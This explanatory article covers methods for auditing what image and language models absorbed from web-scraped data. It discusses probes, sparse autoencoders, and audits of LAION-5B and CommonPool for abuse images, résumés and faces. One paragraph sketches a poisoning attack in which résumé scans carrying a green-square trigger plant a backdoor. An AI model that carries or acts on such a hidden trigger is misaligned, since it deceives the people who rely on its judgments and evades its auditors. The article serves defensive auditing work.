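# Using a model's internal features to audit what it absorbed from its training data

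## What it means for a model to absorb its training data

Modern image and language models learn from data that automated programs copy from the web, far more than anyone could look through. Some of it is harmful, some is private, and some may be poisoned, meaning that somebody planted it to corrupt models trained on it. Developers, regulators and outside researchers want to know what a given model absorbed from this data. They can inspect the training examples, which is a data audit, or the trained model's inner workings, which is an internal audit. An internal audit requires more access and more interpretation, so it is worth doing only where it finds something that a data audit would not.

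A scanned résumé makes a good test case. DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images that researchers scraped from the web and released in 2023 for training image models. Its predecessor, LAION-5B, supplied training data for the image generator Stable Diffusion. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool and searched the text inside the images for words such as "resume". They matched 168 résumés to real people online, mostly through LinkedIn, and estimated from these that the whole collection contains at least 136,000 such résumés. Most of the 168 show contact details, and some also include a photograph, a date of birth or a government ID number.

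### Presence, absorption and expression

Suppose one of those scans ends up in the training data of an image generator. The scan's owner could ask whether it is in the dataset (presence), whether training on it changed what the model represents or does (absorption), and whether the model will ever show her résumé to a stranger (expression). A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. Hong and colleagues established presence, and they note that personal information in a dataset does not necessarily leak from a model.

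The clearest demonstrations of the gap come from text. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe how Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book when given a short snippet from its opening. The same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, although that book was in the training data too. The output did include names of characters that were not in the prompt, so the model had learned something about the book, though possibly only from online reviews.

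Models absorb text without expressing it often enough to matter. As Lemley and Cooper point out, a company can put a filter between its model and the public, which hides text the model has stored. Even without a filter, the right prompt may be hard to find. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) therefore do not count a failed attempt to extract a text as evidence that the model never saw it.

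They also warn about the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a model copied its output from its training data when it didn't. When they gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the start of a Wikipedia passage, it sometimes completed the next ten tokens (words or word pieces) exactly. It did this about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages inside it, because short stretches of text are often predictable. Likewise, an image generator can draw a convincing résumé, with a name and phone number, without copying anyone's.

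### How an example gets into a model

A model is a stack of layers, and each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes on a new list. The settings of that arithmetic are the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. When someone feeds in the résumé scan, each layer computes a list of numbers (a vector) for that image, called the layer's activation. A different image gives a different activation from the same weights.

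Training sets the weights. The training program gives the model a batch of examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and computes the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Then it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The résumé affects the finished model through these adjustments, but a vast number of other examples change the same weights, so nobody can open the file and point to the résumé. Lemley and Cooper stress that the people who build the models generally do not know where it is either, so the companies are not concealing its location.

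Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining is the long first run over broad data, such as a web scrape. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later run on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. An auditor who has checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can compare their activations on the same inputs and look for what changed. This is called model comparison or model diffing.

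### What harmful, private and poisoned content turn into

A model mostly absorbs harmful content as general concepts. It learns what violence looks like from thousands of violent images, and would learn it without any one of them. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) looks for such concepts in CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. Its method breaks CLIP's weights into component directions, and a language model then rates each direction against seven categories of unsafe content, including hate, self-harm and sexual content. The researchers switched off the directions that matched most strongly to make image search safer. A direction of this kind does not show which training images produced it.

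With private content, the worry is that the model retains one person's photograph or résumé closely enough to reproduce it. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) defines memorisation broadly, as being able to reconstruct a near-exact copy of a training example from the model by any means. Extraction is the narrower case in which someone gets the copy out by prompting. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports extracting more than a hundred near-identical copies of training images from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, including identifiable photographs of people. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) notes a clear correlation between how often an image recurs in the data and how often extraction succeeds. This matters for the résumés because Hong and colleagues found 20 of their 168 duplicated across image-hosting sites. Membership inference is a more modest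 test of whether a given example was in the training data.

Poisoned content can install a backdoor, a rule that the model follows only when a trigger is present. An attacker might post hundreds of résumé scans with a small green square in one corner and captions praising the candidate. A model that trains on them could behave normally on ordinary résumés but rate any page with the trigger, the green square, highly. An auditor who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by trying inputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls methods that see only outputs unreliable for finding backdoors.

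The type of content only loosely determines the form in which a model absorbs it. For example, a model can memorise a résumé and also use it, along with thousands of others, to learn a harmless general concept of what a résumé looks like.

### Linear probes

The simplest way to look for a concept inside a model is a linear probe. The auditor collects images with and without the property of interest (résumé or no résumé), runs them through the model, and records the activation *h* at one layer for each. Then the auditor fits a classifier of the form

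$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *w* is a list of learned weights, one for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model itself stays as it was. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who introduced the term, compare probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network. If the probe does well on images held back from the fitting, the layer contains information about the property in an easily readable form.

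A probe can find information in a model's features that training did not put there. In one of Alain and Bengio's tests, on handwritten digits, the probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network with random weights. A probe on the audited model therefore needs a comparison, such as the same probe on an untrained copy or on a model that never saw the suspect data.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small language model, Olmo-1B, on different amounts of toxic text. They kept the amount of filtered web text constant and added posts from the toxic forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan data than in the model with none, and more of the model's components gave very accurate probes.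 The models also wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan data rose. But when the team pushed activations away from the toxic direction during generation, the models trained on more 4chan data produced less toxic text, up to a point. The team's explanation is that a more distinct concept is easier to suppress. A strong internal sign of toxicity is therefore a poor guide for auditors to what users of the finished product will see.

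### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to list what is in an activation without naming it beforehand. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, define it in three lines. For an activation **x**, the encoder gives each dictionary feature *i* a strength:

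$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the features' directions **d**, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector **c**:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

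$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on using features, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the *K* strongest features, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the résumé scan gives the activation (4, 2, 1). One feature has the direction (1, 0, 0) and is active on pages of dense print. Another has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and is active on passport-style portraits. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions and all the constants are zero.

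- The print feature gets strength 4.
- The portrait feature gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
- A beach feature with the direction (−0.6, 0, 0.8) gets −1.6, which ReLU turns into 0.

The reconstruction is 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (4, 1.2, 1.6). Subtracting it from the activation leaves the reconstruction residual, (0, 0.8, −0.6). Its squared length is 1, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 1 + 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 1.6.

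So the SAE reasonably describes the scan as print plus a portrait. But if what distinguishes this woman's résumé from others lies along (0, 0.8, −0.6), the SAE's features will miss it completely. The residual can be large in practice. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and reported that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

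People, or other language models, supply names like "print" and "portrait" after looking at the inputs that activate a feature most. These names are not part of the mathematics, and researchers dispute how much they show. Templeton and colleagues found features for scam emails and for biological weapons, but they caution against reading much into the mere existence of these features, because representing something, being able to do it and doing it are different.

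### Data attribution

Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples by estimating how some measure of the model would have changed if a given example had been left out of training or given more weight. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the ranking of examples depends on the measure, the change to the data and the retraining process the auditor has in mind, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

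### Judging a detector

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a hit. Precision is the share of hits that are correct. The keyword search by Hong and colleagues returned 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 were legible résumés and not obvious fakes, a precision of 22%. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector finds. The keyword search's recall is unknown because nobody has counted the résumés that lack the keywords, which is one reason 136,000 is a lower bound. CommonPool's curators measured both precision and recall for the software that finds faces for blurring. Its precision was about 76% and its recall about 91%, so roughly one in four detections was wrong and the software missed about one face in eleven.

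The false positive rate is the share of items without the target content that the detector flags. At web scale, even a low rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones. Suppose that 12.8 million images include 1,000 résumés, and that a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 900 résumés and about 128,000 other images, so fewer than one in a hundred flags will be correct.

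AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. A high AUROC can hide low recall at the false positive rates an auditor would accept. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called Binoculars on peer reviews written by people and by GPT-4o. Its AUROC was 0.957, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 34.5% of the machine-written reviews. When positives are rare, recall at a low false positive rate is much more useful to an auditor than AUROC.

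### What each method needs

The choice of audit method often depends on access. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, and with them the activations and gradients. Access to the training data is separate from both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators of the leading companies' models rarely if ever get either the data or the internals. Much of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models and open datasets such as CommonPool.

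| Method | Training data | Weights | Earlier checkpoint | Possible from outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Extraction by prompting | To confirm a match | No | No | Yes |
| Membership inference | The example in question | Helpful | No | Sometimes |
| Linear probe | No, but labelled examples of the property | Yes | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | No, but a large sample of inputs | Yes | No | No |
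| Model comparison | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data attribution | Yes | Yes | For some methods | No |

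## Inspecting web-scraped image datasets directly

A data audit of LAION-5B or CommonPool starts from a very long table of image links and captions, without the pictures themselves. The curators of both datasets took the links and captions from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web. The captions are the short descriptions that websites attach to pictures for people who cannot see them. The curators also added some computed columns. In LAION-5B, these include a score for how well the caption fits the picture, and estimated probabilities that the picture is sexually explicit ("unsafe") or has a watermark. Anyone who wants the pictures has to run a program that downloads them again from the original websites.

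Web-scraped image datasets can be too large for people to inspect in full. LAION-5B has about 5.85 billion image-text pairs, and a person viewing one image every second, without sleep, would need 185 years to see them all. Auditors therefore use software to select candidate images and then have people check those. They select candidates in six main ways.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
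|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Copies of images already on a list | New images and altered copies |
| Classifier | New images of a type it has learned | Untypical examples, while flagging many innocent images |
| Caption keywords | Images whose captions name the content | Vague, coded, wrong or foreign-language captions |
| Embedding search | Images that resemble an example or a description | Content unlike the examples, while returning related but innocent images |
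| Text recognition | Names, numbers and addresses printed in the image | Blurred or handwritten text, and anything without text |
| Random sample with human review | Common content, including content nobody expected | Rare content |

### Matching known images

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of illegal images, and an auditor can check a dataset against those lists without looking at the images.

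Cryptographic hashes, such as MD5, change completely when one pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. Perceptual hashes are similar for pictures that look alike. A typical perceptual hash program shrinks the image to a standard size, measures features such as changes in brightness, and records them as a string of numbers. Two images match if the distance between their strings is below a threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures.

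Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the perceptual hash that companies use most widely to detect child abuse images. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. At a strict threshold, it missed 24.1% of the pairs a person would call identical and wrongly matched one pair. At a looser threshold, it missed 17.8% and wrongly matched 32 pairs. They had no access to illegal images and accept that error rates on those may be somewhat lower. Still, these results fall far short of the requirement that Microsoft and its partners set for such a tool in 2008, which was to recognise at least 99% of illegal images.

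A larger gap is that hash matching cannot find an image that nobody has reported.

### The search of LAION-5B

The best-known audit of a web-scraped dataset combined several of these steps. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). People who worked with the dataset had long suspected that it contained some, but nobody had counted, partly for legal reasons. Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Hendrix for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that researchers may not look for such images and must report any they come across.

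His team therefore never downloaded or viewed the pictures. It sent links to the PhotoDNA service, which fetched each image and checked it against known material. The team then passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which is allowed to view them. The audit began with an outside tip, but the links in that tip produced no PhotoDNA matches, so the team would have reported a clean result if it had stopped there.

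At the service's default limit of five queries a second, checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. So the team started with the rows most likely to contain CSAM, mainly those that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe. It examined more than 32 million entries in all, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), or about half a percent of the dataset.

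The team then used the confirmed matches to start an embedding search. An embedding is the vector that a model such as CLIP computes for a whole image, and images with similar subjects have vectors close together. The team looked up the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image and sent those to PhotoDNA too. In one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 neighbours, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

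The team used two more methods to find images that PhotoDNA could not. A classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, scored images that were not on any list, and C3P checked the highest-scoring ones. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children also supplied cryptographic hashes, which the team compared with hashes in the dataset's metadata. This finds only exact copies, but it works even when an image's link is dead.

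404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the audit found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts validated 1,008. Thiel called the result a significant undercount because, according to IT World Canada, the hash lists are incomplete, many images had gone offline, the team did not have LAION's original copies, and the classifiers it used to decide where to look were not very accurate. About 30% of the links the team checked were dead. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true total could be two to five times what the team found.

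### LAION's recount

LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. In early 2023 it had computed exact hashes of the original images to defend against people who poison the dataset by swapping the picture behind a link. LAION (2024) compared these with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with 3,114 more from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links and deleted them without opening any.

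LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound because it checked every row against everything the two organisations knew about. It thinks more than half of the matching links were already dead. It says that, given this upper bound, claims of many thousands of links are wrong.

This is right about the number of working links to files on those lists, which differs from the number of abuse images in LAION-5B. An exact hash misses a copy that a website has resized, and the lists leave out images that nobody has reported. Thiel's team found many such images, which outside parties then verified. Dead links also matter when auditing a model, because a model whose developer downloaded the pictures in 2022 was trained on some that have since vanished from the web. So 3,226 is better read as a lower bound than as an estimate, although outside experts confirmed fewer than a third of those items.

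Anyone with the old version of the dataset could compare it with a published cleaned version and use the missing rows as a directory of abuse images. Thiel had raised this problem with Hendrix before LAION solved it by deleting about 65 million rows at once, to hide the few thousand illegal ones among them. LAION removed every row with an unsafe score above 0.95 whose text also contained suspicious keywords. A stricter version, which aims to exclude most explicit material, uses a cut-off of 0.45 and drops about 176 million rows.

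LAION says it chose a cutoff of 0.95 because no match scored lower, but in its log of the work it mentions 92 items from Thiel that did. An auditor who relied on the score alone would have missed them.

### Classifiers

Anybody can check a watermark detector by eye because watermarks are harmless, whereas only a few authorised bodies can check how often an abuse classifier is wrong. LAION-5B includes a watermark score for each image. For *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,308 random LAION-5B images by hand and found watermarks on 176. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the score had a precision of 34.09% and a recall of 51.13%, which works out at 264 flagged images, 90 of which had watermarks. Its AUROC was 0.74. A developer who used the score to respect photographers' wishes would keep about half of the watermarked images and remove nearly two clean images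 for each watermarked one removed.

Newer detectors did not do much better. Lee and colleagues tested one based on YOLOv8, a common object-detection model. On a standard benchmark, where half of the images have watermarks, its precision was 97% and its recall 96%. On 955 random images from CommonPool, its precision fell to 43% and its recall to 52%.

Some loss of precision was inevitable because only 11% of the CommonPool images have watermarks, which leaves more clean images to misclassify. That alone would have lowered precision only to about 83%. The rest of the drop occurred because the detectors tended to mistake any text in an image for a watermark, and many web images contain text. An auditor should therefore measure a classifier's error rates on a labelled sample of the dataset under audit rather than rely on its published benchmark score.

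### Embedding search

Embedding search needs only an example or a description of what to look for, with no training. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, compared it with a trained classifier for finding pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B with 400 million captioned images. These scans, which expectant parents often post for friends and family, can show the mother's name, the hospital and the date.

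The team used 22 example images and 100 descriptions as queries, and counted an image as a hit if its CLIP embedding was close enough to any of them. It also trained classifiers on the CLIP embeddings of labelled images. The best was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between ultrasounds and other images. The results below are from a test set that was half ultrasounds.

| Method | Ultrasounds missed | Other images wrongly flagged |
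|---|---|---|
| Search with example images | 34.75% | 10.55% |
| Search with descriptions | 25.05% | 8.52% |
| Trained classifier | 4.04% | 1.41% |

The difference probably arises because CLIP places babies and pregnant women close to ultrasounds. A search by distance cannot easily tell them apart, but a classifier can learn which differences matter. Embedding search is still a good way to find the first examples for training a classifier.

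On the whole of LAION-400M the classifier flagged 1,364 images. Removing duplicates left 1,045, and checking by hand left 833.

These totals are surprisingly small, since a false positive rate of 1.41% on 400 million images would mean about 5.6 million false flags. But the team had deliberately filled its test set with difficult cases, such as ultrasounds of other body parts, and most web images are much easier to reject. The ultrasound classifier's false positive rate was thousands of times lower on web images than on that test set, although the watermark detector did worse on web images than on its benchmark.

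Lohanimit and colleagues also looked for ultrasounds that the classifier had missed. They inspected the 1,872 images that the classifier had narrowly rejected out of one million from the dataset, and found no pregnancy ultrasounds. This is limited evidence that the classifier missed few, because it had flagged only three or four images per million. Finding no misses in a million images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about three misses per million. Across the whole dataset, that rate would mean about 1,200 missed ultrasounds, more than the team found.

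### Captions and text inside images

Captions are already in the table, so searching them takes very little work. Abeba Birhane and co-authors used them in an early audit of LAION-400M and LAION-2B (the English part of LAION-5B). They found hate speech in both, and more of it in the larger dataset. Google's developers had also examined LAION-400M, which they used to train the image generator Imagen. They found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes, and did not release Imagen to the public at the time.

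Before its first release, LAION tried to filter out abuse images with terms such as "underaged". Such keywords work badly because, as Thiel pointed out to Hendrix, people who share these images do not describe them that way. The filter also relied on a model to match the terms with pictures, and a model barely learns a legal concept like "underaged" from captions.

An audit can also miss most of what it is looking for if it searches only one kind of data. Lee and colleagues searched 4.8 million English-captioned images from CommonPool for copyright notices and found 10,585 in captions, 4,307 in text inside the images and 108,951 in Exif data, the hidden record of date, device and owner that cameras and editing programs attach to a file. Fewer than 800 of these overlapped, so searching captions alone would have found less than a tenth of the total.

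Searching the text inside images requires optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of writing into text. In their audit of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues ran OCR on their whole sample of 12.8 million images, then searched the results with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal details. Presidio flagged names in the text of 3.3 million images. Many of its detections were false, because it also mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers. The team used Presidio only to choose what to inspect, and counted only findings that a person had checked. These checks found passports, driving licences, social security numbers, and credit cards showing the name and security code.

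The estimate of 136,000 résumés comes from the same procedure. The team counted a résumé only if at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year, matched a public profile or news article. The 168 matches in its 0.1% sample scale up to about 168,000 in the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval from 136,000 to 200,000. The 136,000 estimate is the lower end of that interval. It excludes the 637 legible résumés that the team could not match, many of which may belong to real people without a public profile. A keyword search of captions found about 14,000 further candidates, too many to check by hand.

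Lohanimit and colleagues measured the accuracy of OCR on 200 of their ultrasound images. For phone numbers, precision was 58% and recall 70%. For names, precision was 62% and recall only 35%, and the software failed to recognise even "Jessica". It had reported 228 distinct names across all 833 images. If the same error rates applied to the full set, about 140 of those names would be real, and the images would contain roughly 400 in total. The privacy risk is greatest where several details appear together, as on invitations to baby showers. The software found a name, a place, a date and a phone number together in 18 images.

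### Random samples

Random sampling is the only one of these steps that does not require the auditor to know beforehand what to look for. It also gives estimates for the whole dataset, with a known margin of error.

Hong and colleagues used a random sample of 100,000 images to test CommonPool's face blurring. The program for downloading the dataset blurs every face that a detector called SCRFD found. The team ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on the sample, and in 1,445 images it found a face where SCRFD had found none. People then checked all 1,445 and saw real human faces in 854, drawings in 357, and no face in 234. Scaled up to CommonPool's 12.8 billion images, that rate gives about 109 million images with real faces that SCRFD missed, with an interval of 100 to 119 million. This is a lower bound, because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed. Most of the faces are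 under 400 square pixels and would be hard to recognise, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name.

Sampling works here because unblurred faces are common. For rare content it is nearly useless. If a fraction *p* of the dataset is illegal, the chance that a random sample of *n* images contains at least one such image is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With 3,226 items in 5.85 billion, *p* is about 0.00000055, and *P*, the chance that a sample of one million images contains at least one of them, is about 42%. An auditor who reviewed a million images from LAION-5B would therefore probably find none, although the dataset contains thousands of illegal images. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the auditor would need to review 5.4 million images, which would take about 1,500 hours at one per second. Since 3,226 is a lower bound, the true chances are higher. If the total were five times as large,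 as in Thiel's highest guess, the chance of finding at least one in a million images would be about 94%. Finding one would still tell the auditor very little about how many there are.

A classifier can scan the whole dataset, but false positives are then the difficulty. Catching 95% of the illegal images while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest would be an excellent result for most of the tools above.

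- It correctly flags 0.95 × 3,226, or about 3,065 images.
- It wrongly flags 0.001 × 5.85 billion, or about 5.85 million images.

Only about one flag in 1,900 is correct. Even with five times as many illegal images, only about one in 380 would be. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in every 1.9 million innocent images.

This is why Thiel's team ran its steps in sequence. A low-precision score is good enough for deciding what to send to PhotoDNA, and PhotoDNA is good enough for deciding what to send to C3P, where people review only the images that remain. But an image has to pass every stage, so each stage's misses add to those of the one before. An illegal picture that LAION's classifier scored as safe was unlikely to reach anyone at C3P unless it resembled a picture already confirmed or its exact hash was on a list.

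### When the data are missing

All of this assumes that the auditor can get the data, but many links soon stop working. In April 2025, two years after CommonPool's release, 21.4% of the links that Hong and colleagues tried failed. The image was gone in about a third of these cases. The website refused access in another fifth, although some of those images still opened in an ordinary browser, presumably because the site was blocking automated downloads.

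Some kinds of content disappear faster than others. Links whose captions mention invoices, credit cards or social security numbers were slightly more likely than average to be dead. Thiel expects abuse images to disappear faster than other content because people work to remove them. A late audit will therefore tend to undercount the material that matters most, even though an earlier model may have been trained on all of it.

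Both datasets also lack the address of the page where each picture appeared. Lee and colleagues explain that the link to the picture itself often leads to a storage company's server, so an auditor cannot tell who published the picture or on what terms.

Withdrawing a dataset also makes it harder to inspect. LAION had good reason to take LAION-5B offline, but the models trained on it stayed in use. Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. Outsiders can now apply for access to Re-LAION, but it lacks the deleted rows. A public website that let people search LAION-5B for their own pictures has also closed, though its code is still available.

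A model may have trained on only part of a dataset. The earliest versions of Stable Diffusion used LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B that a program had selected for attractive pictures. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that a strict setting of this program disproportionately keeps pictures whose captions mention women and tends to drop those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people. A rate measured on all of LAION-5B can therefore be wrong for the model, so an auditor needs the subset the developer used.

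Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most newer models. Taylor and colleagues quote the 2024 documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which mentions only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public data. They suspect that the scrutiny of LAION, an open dataset, made developers more secretive. Thiel expects other image generators to have the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies can check.

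The EU's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's 2025 template, developers must name the large public datasets they used, list the web domains they scraped most, and describe in general terms how they removed illegal material. They do not have to publish the examples themselves or provide a way to search them. The owner of a scanned résumé might learn from such a summary that a developer used CommonPool, but she could not find out whether her résumé was in a privately scraped corpus.

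## Checking whether content in the dataset reached the model

After a data audit finds something, the easiest way to learn whether a model absorbed it is to test the model's outputs. A single output is weak evidence, because an image generator that draws a mechanic as a man may have learned this from captions about mechanics, or may draw men whenever the prompt doesn't specify a gender. An auditor can get stronger evidence by measuring how often each of thousands of words accompanies pictures of men or of women in the dataset, then checking whether the skew in the model's outputs correlates with the skew in the data. If it does, the data are probably the source. An internal audit is worth the extra work only if it finds something that this comparison misses.

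### Counting the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues made this comparison for gender in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). They first had to find out who appears in the dataset, since captions often leave that out. They ran a detector that draws a box around each person on a September 2022 copy of the dataset, which had about 376 million of its images. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and people don't reliably agree about gender in images that small. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. A person who checked 200 images found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them.

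Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team trained a smaller classifier on 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used it to label the rest. The classifier was 95% accurate on one outside dataset and 90% accurate on another. These labels record how a person looks to an observer, which may differ from how that person identifies.

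The team labelled perceived race in a similar way, using seven categories, but these labels are much less reliable. On 648 images, the classifier's agreement with human annotators was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agreement between the two annotators was barely higher, at 0.65. The two annotators often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race in more than half of the boxes.

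The team then selected every image whose caption contains one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those images with the people in the whole dataset.

| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

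People perceived as Middle Eastern are therefore about three times as common next to crime words as they are in general. Captions of pictures of them are also the most often negative. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 40% of those for pictures of them are negative, compared with 33% for men and 21% for women.

A word match does not show who did what. The person in the picture could be a victim, a police officer or an actor. The labels could also inflate the figure. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when the person was mostly hidden, and they had trained the race classifier on images that they found through country names and similar keywords. If it learned to associate desert uniforms with the Middle East, it would overstate the link with violence. Still, tripling is a large effect, and it would take a lot of mislabelling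 to produce all of it. (The team also used SAEs to list the topics that go with each group, but applied them to descriptions of the images and not to a model trained on them.)

### Comparing the dataset with the models

The findings so far concern what the dataset contains. To measure what the model absorbed, the team took 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two published lists. For each word, it collected the captions that contain it, kept those whose images show only women or only men, and computed the share that show women. If 1,000 captions with the word "nurse" remain and 850 of their images show women, the dataset's score for "nurse" is 0.85. The team used only words that appear in at least 100 captions, which left 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other.

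CLIP produces embeddings, not pictures, so the team tested whether its embedding for a word lies closer to pictures of women or of men. The measure of closeness is the cosine, which is high when two embeddings point in similar directions. For a word *c*, let *a* be its average cosine with a set of pictures of women, *b* its average cosine with a set of pictures of men, and *s* the standard deviation of its cosines with all these pictures together. The score is

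$$d(c) = \frac{a - b}{s}$$ A positive score means that CLIP places the word closer to women. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all the words on the same scale.

Because Stable Diffusion generates images, the team could count the women in its output. The team prompted versions 1.1 and 1.4 with "A picture of a" followed by the word, and generated 100 images per word with each version, 742,000 in total. It then kept only the images that show exactly one person of clear gender and counted the women in those.

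The models' scores closely follow the data's scores. For CLIP, the correlation was 0.84 (R² = 0.71) when the test pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.75 (R² = 0.57) and 0.80 (R² = 0.64) with pictures from two other collections. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. The results were weaker for the shorter word list, probably because it contains many general adjectives that captions often apply to things other than people.

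### What "60–70% predicted" means

Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by writing that the data linearly predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. It is easy to read too much into that. R² compares the errors of a straight-line prediction with the errors of always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (y_c - \hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here *y* is the model's score for a word, *ŷ* is the score that the line predicts from the dataset, and *ȳ* is the model's average score over all words. An R² of 0.64 means that the squared errors are 36% as large as they would be if we guessed the average for every word, so the typical error is about 60% as large (the square root of 0.36). If the share of women in generated pictures varied from word to word with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the line would typically be off by 18 points. An error that large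 makes the line a poor predictor for any particular word, though it is still useful across the whole vocabulary.

Rebalancing the dataset would not necessarily remove 60–70% of the bias. Girrbach and colleagues compared already trained models with an existing dataset and did not retrain any of them. Showing causation would require training the same model on altered data, as Li and colleagues did when they varied the amount of 4chan text. A causal reading is still quite plausible for the CLIP models, since they were pretrained on LAION-400M. It is somewhat weaker for the Stable Diffusion models, which were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, because Girrbach and colleagues used LAION-400M as a stand-in that they expected to be similar.

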